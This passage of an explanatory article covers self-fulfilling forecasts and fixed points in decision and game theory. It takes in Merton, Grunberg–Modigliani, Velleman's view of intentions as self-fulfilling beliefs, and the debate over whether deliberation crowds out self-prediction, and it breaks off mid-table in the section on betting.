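# Self-fulfilling forecasts and common-knowledge equilibria in decision and game theory

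## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A self-fulfilling forecast helps cause what it forecasts when someone makes or believes it. A student who feels certain of failing an exam may spend the evenings worrying instead of studying, and then fail. Depositors who hear that a bank is about to collapse may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank then collapses because it has lent out much of what it took in and cannot repay everyone at once. The student's forecast is about her own conduct, while each depositor's is about a group that includes him. Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose, and game theory studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Both have to deal with such forecasts because people who are about to act usually have some opinion about what they and others will do.

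Merton, the sociologist who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", defined it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) as a false conception of a situation that leads to new behaviour, which then makes the conception true. His example was an invented bank, the Last National Bank, which was solvent and flourishing until a Wednesday in 1932, when a rumour of insolvency reached enough depositors to make the rumour true. In a footnote he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prophecy fails. Such forecasts are now usually called self-defeating. For example, a forecast of a traffic jam defeats itself if enough drivers hear it and take another road. Merton distinguished both kinds from the astronomer's forecast of Halley's comet, which is accurate and has no influence on the comet's orbit.

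Merton requires a self-fulfilling forecast to start out false, which is too narrow for most purposes, and King and Mertens (2023) drop the requirement in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*. Suppose a teacher hears that a pupil will do well and sets the pupil harder work, and the pupil does well because of it. King and Mertens count the forecast as self-fulfilling even if the pupil would otherwise have found another motivation and done just as well. They do not count it when a gifted pupil's essay earns a high mark on any standard, even if the forecast would have led the teacher to give a weaker essay the same mark. On this view, whether a forecast is self-fulfilling depends on the causal route from forecast to outcome. The fact that a forecast came true is poor evidence about that route, since Merton's prophet can cite the ruined bank as proof that he was right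 all along, even though his forecast caused the ruin.

### Response functions and fixed points

Let p be the forecast probability of an event, and let the response function f(p) be the event's probability once people believe p. For the comet, f is flat because no forecast changes the probability of its return. Elsewhere, f rises if a higher forecast makes the event more likely and falls if it makes the event less likely. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is accurate given its own effects.

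Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use "self-fulfilling" and "fixed point" as synonyms, and much of the technical literature is also loose about the distinction. The distinction is useful, however. If f is constant at 0.3, then 0.3 is a fixed point even though no forecast influences anything. If a rumour puts the chance of a bank run at 0.9 and thereby raises the real chance from 0.1 to 0.5, it helps cause what it forecasts but is still badly wrong.

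For a single event, a fixed point always exists if the resulting probability f(p) is a continuous function of the forecast p. On a graph of f(p) against p, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal f(p) = p. At p = 0 the curve is on or above the diagonal, because a probability cannot be less than 0, and at p = 1 it is on or below the diagonal, because a probability cannot be more than 1. A continuous curve cannot get from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to any finite number of outcomes. It states that every continuous function from probability distributions over the outcomes to such distributions has at least one fixed point. By Banach's theorem, there is exactly one fixed point if f is a contraction, meaning that any change in the forecast changes f(p) by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change.

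If the response function is not continuous, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose a contrarian stays at home for certain if the forecast probability of his staying is below one half, and goes out for certain otherwise. His response function f(p) is 1 for p below 0.5 and 0 from there on. Its graph jumps over the diagonal f(p) = p, so no forecast told to him can be accurate. A milder contrarian, with f(p) = 1 − p, has a fixed point at 0.5.

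### Can a published prediction allow for its own effect?

If people react to a published forecast, the forecaster can correct for the reaction, but people then react to the corrected forecast, which needs correcting in turn, without end. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928, and some concluded that correct public prediction of social events was impossible. In 1954 two articles used Brouwer's theorem to show that it was possible. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) used a market as its example, and Herbert Simon's article used elections.

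Suppose, to put Simon's case in numbers, that a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 reduces her share by half a point because some of her supporters stay at home. If a newspaper publishes 60, she gets 55. If it publishes 55, she gets 57.5. If it publishes 56⅔, she loses 3⅓ points and gets 56⅔. A correct public forecast therefore exists, but it differs from the correct private forecast, which is 60.

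*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) recounts how Grunberg and Modigliani's market works in the same way. Suppliers base their decisions partly on the price they expect, and their expectation depends on the published forecast P, so the actual price is p = R(P) for some function R. If R is continuous and bounded, some forecast P* satisfies R(P*) = P*.

Readers sometimes took the theorem to be about the chain of corrections. The philosopher Roger Buck argued in 1963 that correct public prediction is possible provided the corrected forecasts converge. Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake in their reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). The milder contrarian shows why. If the forecast is 0.2, his response is 0.8, and if the forecast is then corrected to 0.8, his response is 0.2, so the corrections alternate forever. Yet a forecast of 0.5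 is accurate, and a forecaster who knows f can calculate it before publishing anything.

Palacio-Vera points out, however, that to know f, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs every equation of the market model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, so a correct prediction might exist without anyone ever finding it. He also reports that Rothschild (1964) extended their model to a market in which farmers plant now and sell later. In that market, a perfect public forecast lets the price settle under certain conditions, while an imperfect one keeps it from ever reaching equilibrium. The existence result also weakens when the forecast has to draw on data about an uncertain economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only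 a very narrow class of data. Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction therefore looks too optimistic. Their theorem refutes a claim of impossibility but gives a working forecaster little help.

In a 1998 letter to a newspaper, the cosmologist John Barrow objected that Simon's argument was invalid because Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices. Voters do either vote or stay at home, and vote totals change in whole votes. But the objection matters little for a large electorate. If the outcome changes only in tiny jumps as the forecast changes, some forecast must still come within one tiny jump of the outcome it produces, and a forecast that is wrong by a vote or two is good enough. The objection is more serious for a single agent, such as the man who always does the opposite of what is forecast.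 The forum essay *Fixed points and free will* answers it by letting the agent respond to a forecast with a probability of acting instead of a definite act. If that probability varies continuously with the forecast, a fixed point exists again, though real agents may not respond so smoothly. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a critique of Simon, similarly argues that the burden of his proof is not really mathematical. This seems right, because the theorem assumes continuity and cannot establish it.

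### A bank run with three fixed points

So far each example has had at most one accurate forecast. Bank runs are more awkward. Oesterheld and colleagues, whose main concern is how to reward forecasters for honesty, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the figure in deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

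f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product on the right is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The formula is an illustration and isn't fitted to data from real banks. Its shape is still plausible, since most people would stay calm after a calm forecast but not after an alarming one.

The newspaper could correct its forecast by finding out what probability results from publishing it, publishing that probability as the new forecast, and repeating the process. The table shows the successive forecasts from two starting points, one on each side of 0.6.

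| Corrections made | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.759 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |

The left column converges to 0.1 and the right column to 0.9. These two fixed points are stable, so repeated correction brings nearby forecasts back to them. The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable, so correction drives nearby forecasts away from it. A newspaper that publishes exactly 0.6 is accurate and can keep publishing it. If it publishes 0.61 instead, the true figure will be about 0.612, and further corrections will move the forecast even further from 0.6.

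Near a fixed point, each correction multiplies the forecast's distance from it by roughly the absolute value of the slope of f there. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9, so the distance shrinks near 0.1 and 0.9 and grows near 0.6. A fixed point is stable if the slope is strictly between −1 and 1, and unstable if the slope is below −1 or above 1. If the slope is negative, the forecasts alternate between the two sides of the fixed point. This happens in the election example, where the slope is −½ and the corrections converge on 56⅔.

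The example also shows that accuracy alone cannot determine which forecast to publish, a difficulty that recurs throughout the subject. A newspaper is right whether it publishes a 0.1 or a 0.9 probability of a bank run, but if it publishes 0.9, a run follows nine times out of ten. Palacio-Vera reaches a related result with a model of a population in which people either do what they expect most others to do ("trackers") or do the opposite ("hermits"). With a good share of hermits, a correct public prediction is possible if a correct private one is. If everybody is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one is not, because the announcement determines what people expect others to do.

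### Three things called a loop

People call all of this circular, or speak of loops, and they mean at least three things by it.

The strangest case is a closed causal chain, in which each event causes the next and the last causes the first. Rennick (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes a man who picks a black kimono from his wardrobe because an oracle has told him he will wear it, but the oracle knows this only because he wears it. In another of her examples, Billy, a game show contestant, has always meant to take two boxes. A predictor who has seen the future tells him he will take one, so he does, and that is what she saw. Nothing outside the loop explains why he took one box rather than two. Such a chain requires information from the future, or something equally exotic. *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation* (2025) lists the options: causes that come after their effects,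 causes simultaneous with their effects, or paths through spacetime that lead back to their own past, which general relativity appears to permit.

Most self-fulfilling forecasts need no causal loop. If someone makes up the claim that you will wear purple tomorrow, and you wear purple because of it, the prophecy fulfilled itself by Rennick's account, but causation runs only from today's remark to tomorrow's clothes. Rennick adds, in a note to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, that a supercomputer that worked out the future from the laws of nature and the present state of the world would not create a causal loop either. This matters for decision theory, whose thought experiments often include very accurate predictors. They can be accurate because they know the agent well.

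The student and the bank are examples of ordinary feedback, in which a forecast causes a later act, and the act may in turn influence a later forecast. A rumour on Monday causes a queue on Tuesday, and the sight of the queue strengthens the rumour on Wednesday. Each cause comes before its effect. Merton thought this was peculiar to human affairs, but the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed, giving the example of an automatic fire-control system, a machine governed only by natural laws. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) discusses this example.

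Dependence can also be circular in reasoning, which need not involve any sequence of events. Suppose a student is deciding whether to begin a demanding revision plan that is worth beginning only if she will keep it up. She needs to forecast what she will do before she can choose, but she cannot make that forecast without knowing what she will choose. The forecast and the choice depend on each other like x and y in a pair of simultaneous equations, and there may be one solution, several or none. The response function applies here as it does to feedback, except that the corrections happen in thought, before anyone has acted. Most of the subject concerns feedback and circular reasoning, and closed causal chains matter mainly as a possibility to rule out.

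### Choosing under a forecast

A few definitions from decision theory and game theory make the circular cases precise. Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet, their phones are dead, and each must go to either the café or the park. Both prefer the café, but they care more about being in the same place. In each cell below, the first number is Ann's utility, a measure of how much she values the outcome, and the second is Ben's.

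| | Ben goes to the café | Ben goes to the park |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to the café** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann goes to the park** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by the agent's credence that the act will bring it. If Ann has credence q that Ben will go to the café, then going there has expected utility 2q for her and going to the park has 1 − q. Going to the café has the higher expected utility if q is above one third.

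A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Both going to the café is one. Both going to the park is worse for both, but it is also an equilibrium because whoever switched would end up alone. In a third equilibrium, each picks the café with probability one third and the park with probability two thirds. It resembles the unstable fixed point of the bank run, because if either thinks the other is even slightly more likely than that to pick the café, the café becomes the better choice.

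Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ on which credences Ann should use to calculate expected utility. EDT recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her choosing it. CDT recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Suppose Ann and Ben think so much alike that, conditional on her choosing either place, her credence that he has chosen the same one is 0.8. Under EDT, the café is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the park 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she should go to the café. CDT instead uses her overall credence about where Ben is, because her going to the café does not cause him to go there. If that credence is 0.3 for the café and 0.7 for the park, the café is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the park 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so CDT recommends the park.

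Given the resemblance between Ann and Ben, her overall credence of 0.3 that Ben is at the café implies that she gives a probability of one sixth to going there herself. A credence about an action the agent is still deliberating over is called an act credence. If Ann's were one half instead, her credence that Ben is at the café would rise to 0.5, the café would be worth 1 and the park 0.5, and CDT would recommend the café. CDT's recommendation therefore depends on what Ann expects to do, even though she is using it to decide what to do.

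## Intention as a belief that makes itself true

The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in a 1989 book that intentions are a kind of self-fulfilling forecast. On his account, a person who intends to take a walk expects to take one, and that expectation leads her to do it. If he is right, self-fulfilling forecasts are as common as decisions. A student who fails an exam because she is certain of failing has also made a self-fulfilling forecast, but nobody would say that she intended to fail. On Velleman's account, her expectation differs from the walker's in why she holds it and in how it leads to the outcome.

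### From Anscombe to Velleman

The account starts from a distinction that G. E. M. Anscombe drew at the beginning of *Intention* (1957) between expressing an intention and making a prediction. "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction and "I am going to take a walk" is usually an expression of intention, although the sentences have the same grammar and both are about the speaker's future. Sometimes the same words can serve as either. If a student says she is going to fail an exam, a listener may take this as a prediction and reply that she surely can't be that bad at the subject, when she means that she will fail it on purpose. Anscombe distinguishes the two by how the speaker would defend them, a prediction with evidence that it will come true and an expression of intention with reasons for doing the thing.

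The two also go wrong in different ways. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. The record is supposed to match the purchases, while the purchases are supposed to match the list, which philosophers call a difference in direction of fit.

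Velleman holds that an intention can have both directions of fit. A 1992 review of his *Practical Reflection* in *The Philosophical Review* reports his example of a customer who tells a waiter "I'll have the salad", both placing an order and predicting what she will eat. Suppose Ann is at the café, choosing between the salad and the soup. Her intention to have the salad is an expectation that she will have it, which she forms because she wants the expectation to come true. The expectation then helps cause her to order the salad. It also represents itself as doing so, since she expects to have the salad as a result of this very expectation. Holton's lecture notes *Velleman on Intention* (2009) give nearly the same definition.

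According to Velleman, expecting to order the salad can lead someone to order it because people have a standing desire to know what they are doing. He imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he has no idea what he is doing there, and who stops until he can work it out. People can satisfy this desire by watching themselves and drawing conclusions, but it is quicker to form an expectation first and then act on it. Once Ann expects to order the salad, she will know what she is doing if she orders it, and will be puzzled by her own behaviour if she orders the soup. Her desire to understand herself therefore gives her some extra motive to do whatever she expects to do.

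Whether Ann's expectation makes itself true depends on how much she values doing what she expected. Suppose she values the soup at 5, the salad at 4, and doing what she expected at 2. If she expects the salad, it is worth 6 to her and the soup 5, so she has the salad. If she expects the soup, it is worth 7 and the salad 4, so she has the soup. Both expectations are fixed points. But if doing what she expected is worth only 0.5, then when she expects the salad, it is worth 4.5 and the soup 5, so she has the soup and her expectation is false. Velleman makes the desire for self-knowledge the central motive in all human behaviour. His critic in *The Philosophical Review* accepts that this motive is powerful and that people often act to live up to their idea of themselves, which is enough to make the mechanism believable for a lunch order. It is much less clear that the desire could tip a choice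 between acts that differ greatly in their appeal.

### Epistemic freedom

If an expectation makes itself true, the usual rule to believe what the evidence supports seems to apply less strictly. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. His argument, applied to Ann's lunch, is as follows.

1. If Ann comes to believe that she will have the salad, she will have the salad.
2. If she comes to believe that she will have the soup, she will have the soup.
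3. Ann knows both of these things.
4. A person may form a belief if she knows that it would be true if she formed it.
5. Ann may therefore form either belief, though not both together.

The premises don't imply that Ann will have the salad or that she will have the soup, and her evidence before choosing doesn't settle the question either. Yet whichever she says she will have, she will be right. As Velleman puts it, "you are entitled to say whatever you like, because you'll have whatever you say". A stranger at the next table isn't entitled to do this, because his guess doesn't affect what Ann orders. If he guesses that she will have the salad and she orders the soup, he is wrong.

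Velleman uses the argument to explain why the future feels open to people who are deciding. Holton's *Free Will XV* quotes him distinguishing two kinds of openness. The future is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature do not fix what will happen, and epistemically open if they do not fix how one must describe it to be correct. Ann's lunch can be epistemically open even if the laws of physics already determine that she will have salad, because she would also have been right to say "soup" if she had said it. Velleman thinks that people have epistemic openness and mistake it for causal openness.

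Velleman holds that Ann may expect to have the salad even after a friend who knows her tastes and habits shows her conclusive evidence that she will have the soup, because if she expected the salad, she would have it. This is more reasonable than it sounds if the evidence predicts her choice by predicting what she will expect, since she then learns only which of two accurate beliefs she will form. If the evidence shows instead that she will have the soup whatever she expects, premise 1 is false and she is no longer free to expect the salad.

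Ann is in much the same position as the newspaper that would be accurate whether it put the probability of a bank run at 0.1 or 0.9. Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, mentions that the puzzle carries over from outright beliefs to credences. Decision theorists have used this. James Joyce draws on Velleman to defend act credences, and a proposal called FixDT has an agent choose among forecasts that are all fixed points.

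### Two kinds of hard case

The exam student already shows that a self-fulfilling expectation of one's own conduct need not be an intention. In a harder example from Holton, an insomniac's belief that he will not fall asleep keeps him awake. He realises that the belief makes itself true, but he doesn't intend to lie awake. Velleman can say that the insomniac has the wrong motive, or none. If he wanted to stay awake, and that was why he believed he would, it would be far more plausible to say that he intended to. This reply works, but it relies heavily on the desire. A night watchman who wants to stay awake, and acts on that desire, already seems to have most of what an intention requires, even before we consider his beliefs.

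Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) offers opposing cases, in which people intend to do something but do not believe that they will do it. A man finds a fallen tree in his way and intends to move it, though he doubts that he is strong enough. Another man intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home. He knows that he tends to ride home without thinking once he is on his bicycle, so if he reflects on it he has no opinion about whether he will stop. If both men really have these intentions, intending an act cannot be the same as believing that one will do it.

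One could say that the first man intends only to try, and that he does expect to try. This doesn't explain the bookstore case, because a man who forgets to stop has not tried to. Holton suggests instead that such people have partial beliefs, and that partial intentions might go with them. If the cyclist stops on seven such evenings out of ten, a credence of 0.7 that he will stop would be accurate, and it would be a fixed point if holding it left him just as likely to stop. But another man might have a credence of 0.7 that a friend will drag him into the bookstore against his wishes. The two men have the same credence, so here too the desire and the self-reference in Velleman's definition have to distinguish them.

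Giving up the link with belief also has a drawback, because belief would explain two features of intentions. First, people plan around them. If Ann intends to be at the café at noon, she can arrange to meet Ben there, which makes little sense if she has no idea whether she will turn up. Second, intentions ought to be consistent with one another. Somebody who intends to be in Leeds at noon and in London at noon has made a mistake, and if intentions are beliefs, the mistake is simply holding inconsistent beliefs. Holton worries that it isn't obvious how Bratman can account for either feature.

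Partial intentions would bring back some of the trouble. Someone who fully intends each of two things should be able to intend both together, a requirement that philosophers call agglomeration. Partial beliefs do not combine in this way. A person with a credence of 0.8 that she will finish her essay today and 0.8 that she will cook dinner may have a credence as low as 0.6 that she will do both. Even for full belief the requirement is disputed, since someone may believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. Holton also describes a position between Velleman's and Bratman's, on which a full intention requires a belief that one will act but is distinct from that belief. This position keeps the benefits for planning and consistency without requiring the belief to produce the act.

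### What could justify the belief?

The most persistent objection concerns timing. Velleman says that Ann's belief is justified because it guarantees its own truth. But it can only do that once she has it, so she has no grounds for it when she forms it. A reviewer in *The Philosophical Review* accepts that the belief and its justification may arise at the same instant, but argues that forming the belief still comes first in the order of explanation. Velleman answers with the example of a customer who tells a waiter, "I'll have the salad." Her statement shapes the world as an order and describes it as a prediction, and he sees no reason why one state of mind could not do both. The reviewer replies that the customer does two things, and that her prediction is reasonable because she has ordered. By analogy, an intention would consist of a decision followed by a belief about what has been decided.

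The same critic also argues that Ann's expectation is not true, because a true belief must match facts that do not depend on it, and her lunch depends on her expectation. He adds that Velleman cannot say that the earlier causes of the expectation make it true. Velleman would then have to accept that those causes would have been different if Ann had expected something else, and he rejects such reasoning from a different present to a different past. The critic's standard for truth is too strict. By that standard, nobody who believed the rumour about Merton's ruined bank, and helped ruin it by withdrawing his savings, could have had a true belief that it would fail. It is more natural to call a forecast true if what it predicts happens, whatever the cause. The critic's objection about justification does not depend on this one and is much harder to answer.

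Holton reports that Rae Langton worries about whether people can form beliefs in this way and whether they would be right to do so. If a closed box contained a card that was whatever colour you believed it to be, you would know that any belief you formed about its colour would be correct. Most people who tried to use this knowledge to make themselves believe that the card was green would fail. Knowing that the belief would be true if they held it does not seem to give them a reason to think that the card is green.

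Antill uses this to explain what goes wrong in premise 4. He distinguishes the aim of acquiring a true belief from the aim of believing what is true. The two nearly always go together, because the usual way to show that a belief about the weather would be true is to find out what the weather will be. But when beliefs are self-fulfilling, Ann can be certain that whichever belief she forms about lunch will be true and still have no idea whether she will have the salad. She is entitled to either belief if all that matters is ending up with a true one, but to neither if forming a belief means settling whether the thing is so, since her evidence doesn't settle it. Antill takes the second view of belief and concludes that adopting a self-fulfilling belief for practical reasons, such as liking salad, is both impermissible and impossible. He also points out that Velleman, in a later article with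 Nishi Shah, described the aim of belief as "believing *p* only if *p*", which seems to favour the second view.

Some philosophers judge ways of forming beliefs by their results, which offers a defence of the first view, epistemic freedom. Antill cites Raleigh as one who openly accepts this defence. But results can also favour beliefs that nobody should hold. Suppose that a scientist would win a grant, and learn many truths with it, only if she came to believe one falsehood. She would have more true beliefs overall, but it would hardly be reasonable for her to believe the falsehood. A defender can rule this out by counting only the truth of the belief in question, which still allows Ann to believe that she will have the salad. Antill accepts that this avoids some of the counterexamples, but wonders what could motivate the restriction if the whole point is to acquire true beliefs. Epistemic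 freedom would also be an unusually radical doctrine. Many philosophers allow that two reasonable people may disagree on the same evidence, but almost none allow one person, following one rule in one situation, to choose freely between believing something and disbelieving it.

The question belongs to an older dispute about whether anyone can believe at will. Cormick and Edelszten (2023), in *"Believing at will is possible"–or is it?*, trace the dispute through Bernard Williams, who argued in 1970 that since beliefs aim at truth, nobody could knowingly acquire one regardless of its truth and still regard it as a belief. Self-fulfilling beliefs look like an exception. In an example of Mark Johnston's, someone offers you a million dollars if you can get yourself to believe that you will be a millionaire. If you manage it, you then have excellent evidence that the belief is true, so you are justified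 in keeping it. The difficulty is acquiring the belief before you have that evidence. Rik Peels, following Velleman, argues that you are justified even beforehand if you know that the belief will make itself true.

Cormick and Edelszten grant Peels that point and argue that it doesn't help him. Suppose that Ann's knowledge about self-fulfilment does justify her in believing that she will have the salad. She had that knowledge a minute ago, when she believed nothing about lunch, and it counted equally in favour of the soup. If all her evidence is the same before and after, it is hard to say what her new belief consists in. One plausible answer is that she now also has the evidence that she has made up her mind. But accepting that answer means granting the critic in *The Philosophical Review* most of what he wanted, since she then makes up her mind before the belief is justified.

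Another reply is to give up the claim that the belief rests on evidence. On this view, Ann asks herself "What shall I have?" rather than "Will I have the salad?" She settles on the salad for its merits as a lunch, and thereby knows what she will do without looking for signs. This is closer to Anscombe, who thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. It is probably the best answer to Antill, because Ann uses her practical reasons only as reasons for having the salad, not as reasons for thinking that she will. It also casts some doubt on Velleman's definition, because a decision that brings a belief with it fits the middle position in Holton's notes at least as well as it fits the claim that the decision is a belief. None of these objections changes the fact that Ann would be right whichever way she decided, which is what decision theorists have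 mostly wanted from Velleman.

### Are prediction and planning the same kind of work?

A 2025 debate on the forum LessWrong examined how intentions produce actions. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed. He turns his attention to the place in his mind that holds his next movements, puts in an image of himself getting up a few seconds from now, and lets the image run. He writes that this feels like a prediction that he is about to get up, but he denies that it is one. He doesn't raise his estimate of his chances above what his record supports, and he refuses to adopt beliefs because they would be useful, even if they would be self-fulfilling. On his account, the image is a plan that controls his muscles.

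This is close to Velleman's description of an intention, except that Velleman calls it a belief and Yudkowsky treats it as a plan. The choice affects how to describe the failure if Yudkowsky puts in the image and then stays in bed. In terms of Anscombe's shopping example, he has either made a false prediction, like the detective, or failed to carry out a plan, like the man with the margarine. Yudkowsky allows that it may also work for people to convince themselves that their beliefs come true, because the conviction happens to overwrite the same controlling image.

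Yudkowsky also argues more generally that planning doesn't have to be a form of prediction. According to active inference, a theory from neuroscience, it is one, because the brain acts by predicting its own sensations and then moving so that the predictions come true. Yudkowsky thinks that the human brain reuses some predictive machinery to send commands, but that this is an accident of evolution. His counterexample is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he says played very well while keeping prediction and planning completely separate.

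One reader agreed with him about an agent that has only a few hypotheses and actions to consider, but disagreed about larger problems. Someone writing a blog post makes decisions about parts of it, such as whether to aim it at readers like Alice or readers like Bob and whether to include a certain idea, rather than comparing every possible string of characters. To judge how well a post for Alice would turn out, she has to predict whether it will contain the idea. But including the idea is also her decision, and it depends on whom the post is for. The reader described switching between treating each part as a choice to make and treating it as a fact about oneself to predict.

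Some invented values show how this can create a loop.

| | Includes the idea | Leaves the idea out |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes for Alice** | 10 | 2 |
| **Writes for Bob** | 1 | 6 |

If the writer expects to leave the idea out, she does better to write for Bob, and once she is writing for Bob, she does better to leave the idea out. Her expectation makes itself true, and she gets 6. If she had expected to include the idea, she would have written for Alice and got 10. A writer who compares all four combinations at once can pick the best one without predicting her own choices. But with thirty such choices there are more than a billion combinations, so she has to take some of her decisions for granted while she works on the others.

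Another participant added that deciding what to do first can raise the same problem. A programmer should redesign a project's foundations now if she is going to build the ambitious version, but patch what exists if she will settle for the modest one. Yet she finds out which version is worth building partly by doing this early work. The participant suspected that greater intelligence would not remove the difficulty, because a more intelligent agent also has a harder time predicting itself.

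These replies show that a planner with limited time needs predictions about her own open decisions, and that this need is not specific to human biology, but they do not show that predicting and planning are the same activity. The writer can still tell "Shall I include the idea?" from "Am I likely to?", even if she needs an answer to one to work on the other. Deep Blue avoided the loop because chess moves come in a fixed order, so it could examine its own later moves as consequences of earlier ones, down to a limited depth, without having to guess them in advance.

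A planner's working assumptions may not be predictions. Anna Salamon's *Believing In* (2024) compares an ordinary belief to a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect, and "believing in" something to a crowdfunding pledge, which helps bring the outcome about. Believing in a bakery means putting resources into it and expecting that further resources would be well spent. The baker may believe in it wholeheartedly and still not be very surprised if it fails.

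Salamon's clearest example is a difficult email. She "believes in" finishing it in three hours, and uses that target to guide dozens of small choices, such as how long to look for the right word and whether to rewrite a paragraph. She knows the email will probably take longer, because it will take three hours only if the printer works, nobody rings and no new confusion turns up. The target is useful even though it is a poor forecast, so it cannot be an intention in Velleman's sense. It is much more like Bratman's example of the man and the fallen tree. Salamon reports that she needed about twenty hours of practice at difficult games before she could play fully to win while expecting to lose.

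Her model also suggests how Bratman might explain why intentions should be consistent. If the baker plans on 200 customers a day, her arrangements for queues and serving times must fit that number whether or not she believes she will reach it, because she acts on all parts of the plan together. In a comment on her essay, Salamon recalls that she once considered self-fulfilling beliefs an uninteresting edge case of the theory of belief. She now thinks they belong with the ordinary ways people organise complicated actions, alone or in groups. One reader doubted that believing in something can be separated so neatly from predicting it, since backing a project makes it more likely to succeed, and its chance of success is a reason to back it.

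## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Suppose that Ann is choosing between the salad and the soup, and says there is a 70 percent chance that she will have the salad. A waiter who knows her habits could sensibly say this, but some decision theorists hold that Ann can't, at least while she is making up her mind. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this view in 1977, saying that probably anyone would find it absurd to assign subjective probabilities to things under one's own control. Isaac Levi later summarized the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, nobody should have act credences, so Ann can't use them to decide between the café and the park, as she did under CDT.

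### What the thesis forbids

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that even the weak thesis needs rewording, because a probability of 0 does not always mean impossibility. For example, the share of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses could fail to settle at one half, even though the probability of this is 0. Levi therefore requires only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she is certain of rules it out.

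The thesis could also mean that people cannot have act credences, that it is irrational to have them, or that they are useless. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek argues against the claim that they are irrational. Levi denies that they are incoherent in themselves but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that does nothing for deliberation. Rabinowicz suggests a milder reading on which the mind has separate parts for forming beliefs and for choosing. The part that forms beliefs would still hold Ann's estimate, but the part that chooses could not use it.

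Levi applies the thesis only to the choice being made now. Ann may predict what she will choose for lunch next Tuesday, just as she would predict a stranger's choice. But the thesis also covers any event whose probability would reveal the probability of the act. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the thesis, he can't have a credence that she will worry, because it would equal his credence that he will go to Iraq.

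The same applies when Ann is deciding where to meet Ben. Her credence that he is at the café is 0.8 given that she goes there and 0.2 given that she goes to the park. If her overall credence that he is at the café is 0.3, her credence that she will go there must be (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or one sixth. So if she is not permitted to have a credence about where she will go, she is not permitted to have an overall credence about where Ben is either.

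Hájek finds it hard to believe that act credences disappear during deliberation. Suppose that this morning he gave himself an even chance of ordering red wine tonight. This credence would have to vanish when he starts to deliberate, and a new one would have to appear when he finishes, although he still remembers the evidence for the first. Or suppose that he knows a great deal about someone's tastes and options and predicts that person's choice with some confidence, then discovers that he is that person. It would be odd if the discovery left him with no opinion. He also points out that even while deciding, he can judge that he is more likely to drink red wine than a shot of petrol. This is very hard to deny, and it suggests that people have at least rough act credences.

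### Betting on one's own lunch

Spohn and Levi both use the common idea that a person's bets reveal her credences. Her betting rate for an event is the price she considers fair for a bet on it, divided by the prize. If she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet at a price of 90, and the bet pays 200 if the event occurs, her betting rate is 90/200, or 0.45.

1. An agent's credence in a proposition is her betting rate for it.
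2. If she has a betting rate for a proposition, whether she accepts a bet on it depends on the ratio of price to prize.
3. Whether she accepts a bet on an act she is now choosing depends instead on the net gain, which is the prize minus the price, because a large enough gain makes that act her best option.
4. She therefore has no betting rate for the act, and no credence that she will perform it.

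Suppose the salad is worth 2 to Ann and the soup 6, in the same units as money. Without a bet, she chooses the soup. Someone offers her one of the following bets that she will have the salad.

| Bet on the salad | Price ÷ prize | Salad with the bet | Soup without the bet | What Ann should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 10, pays 15 | 0.67 | 7 | 6 | Bet and have the salad |
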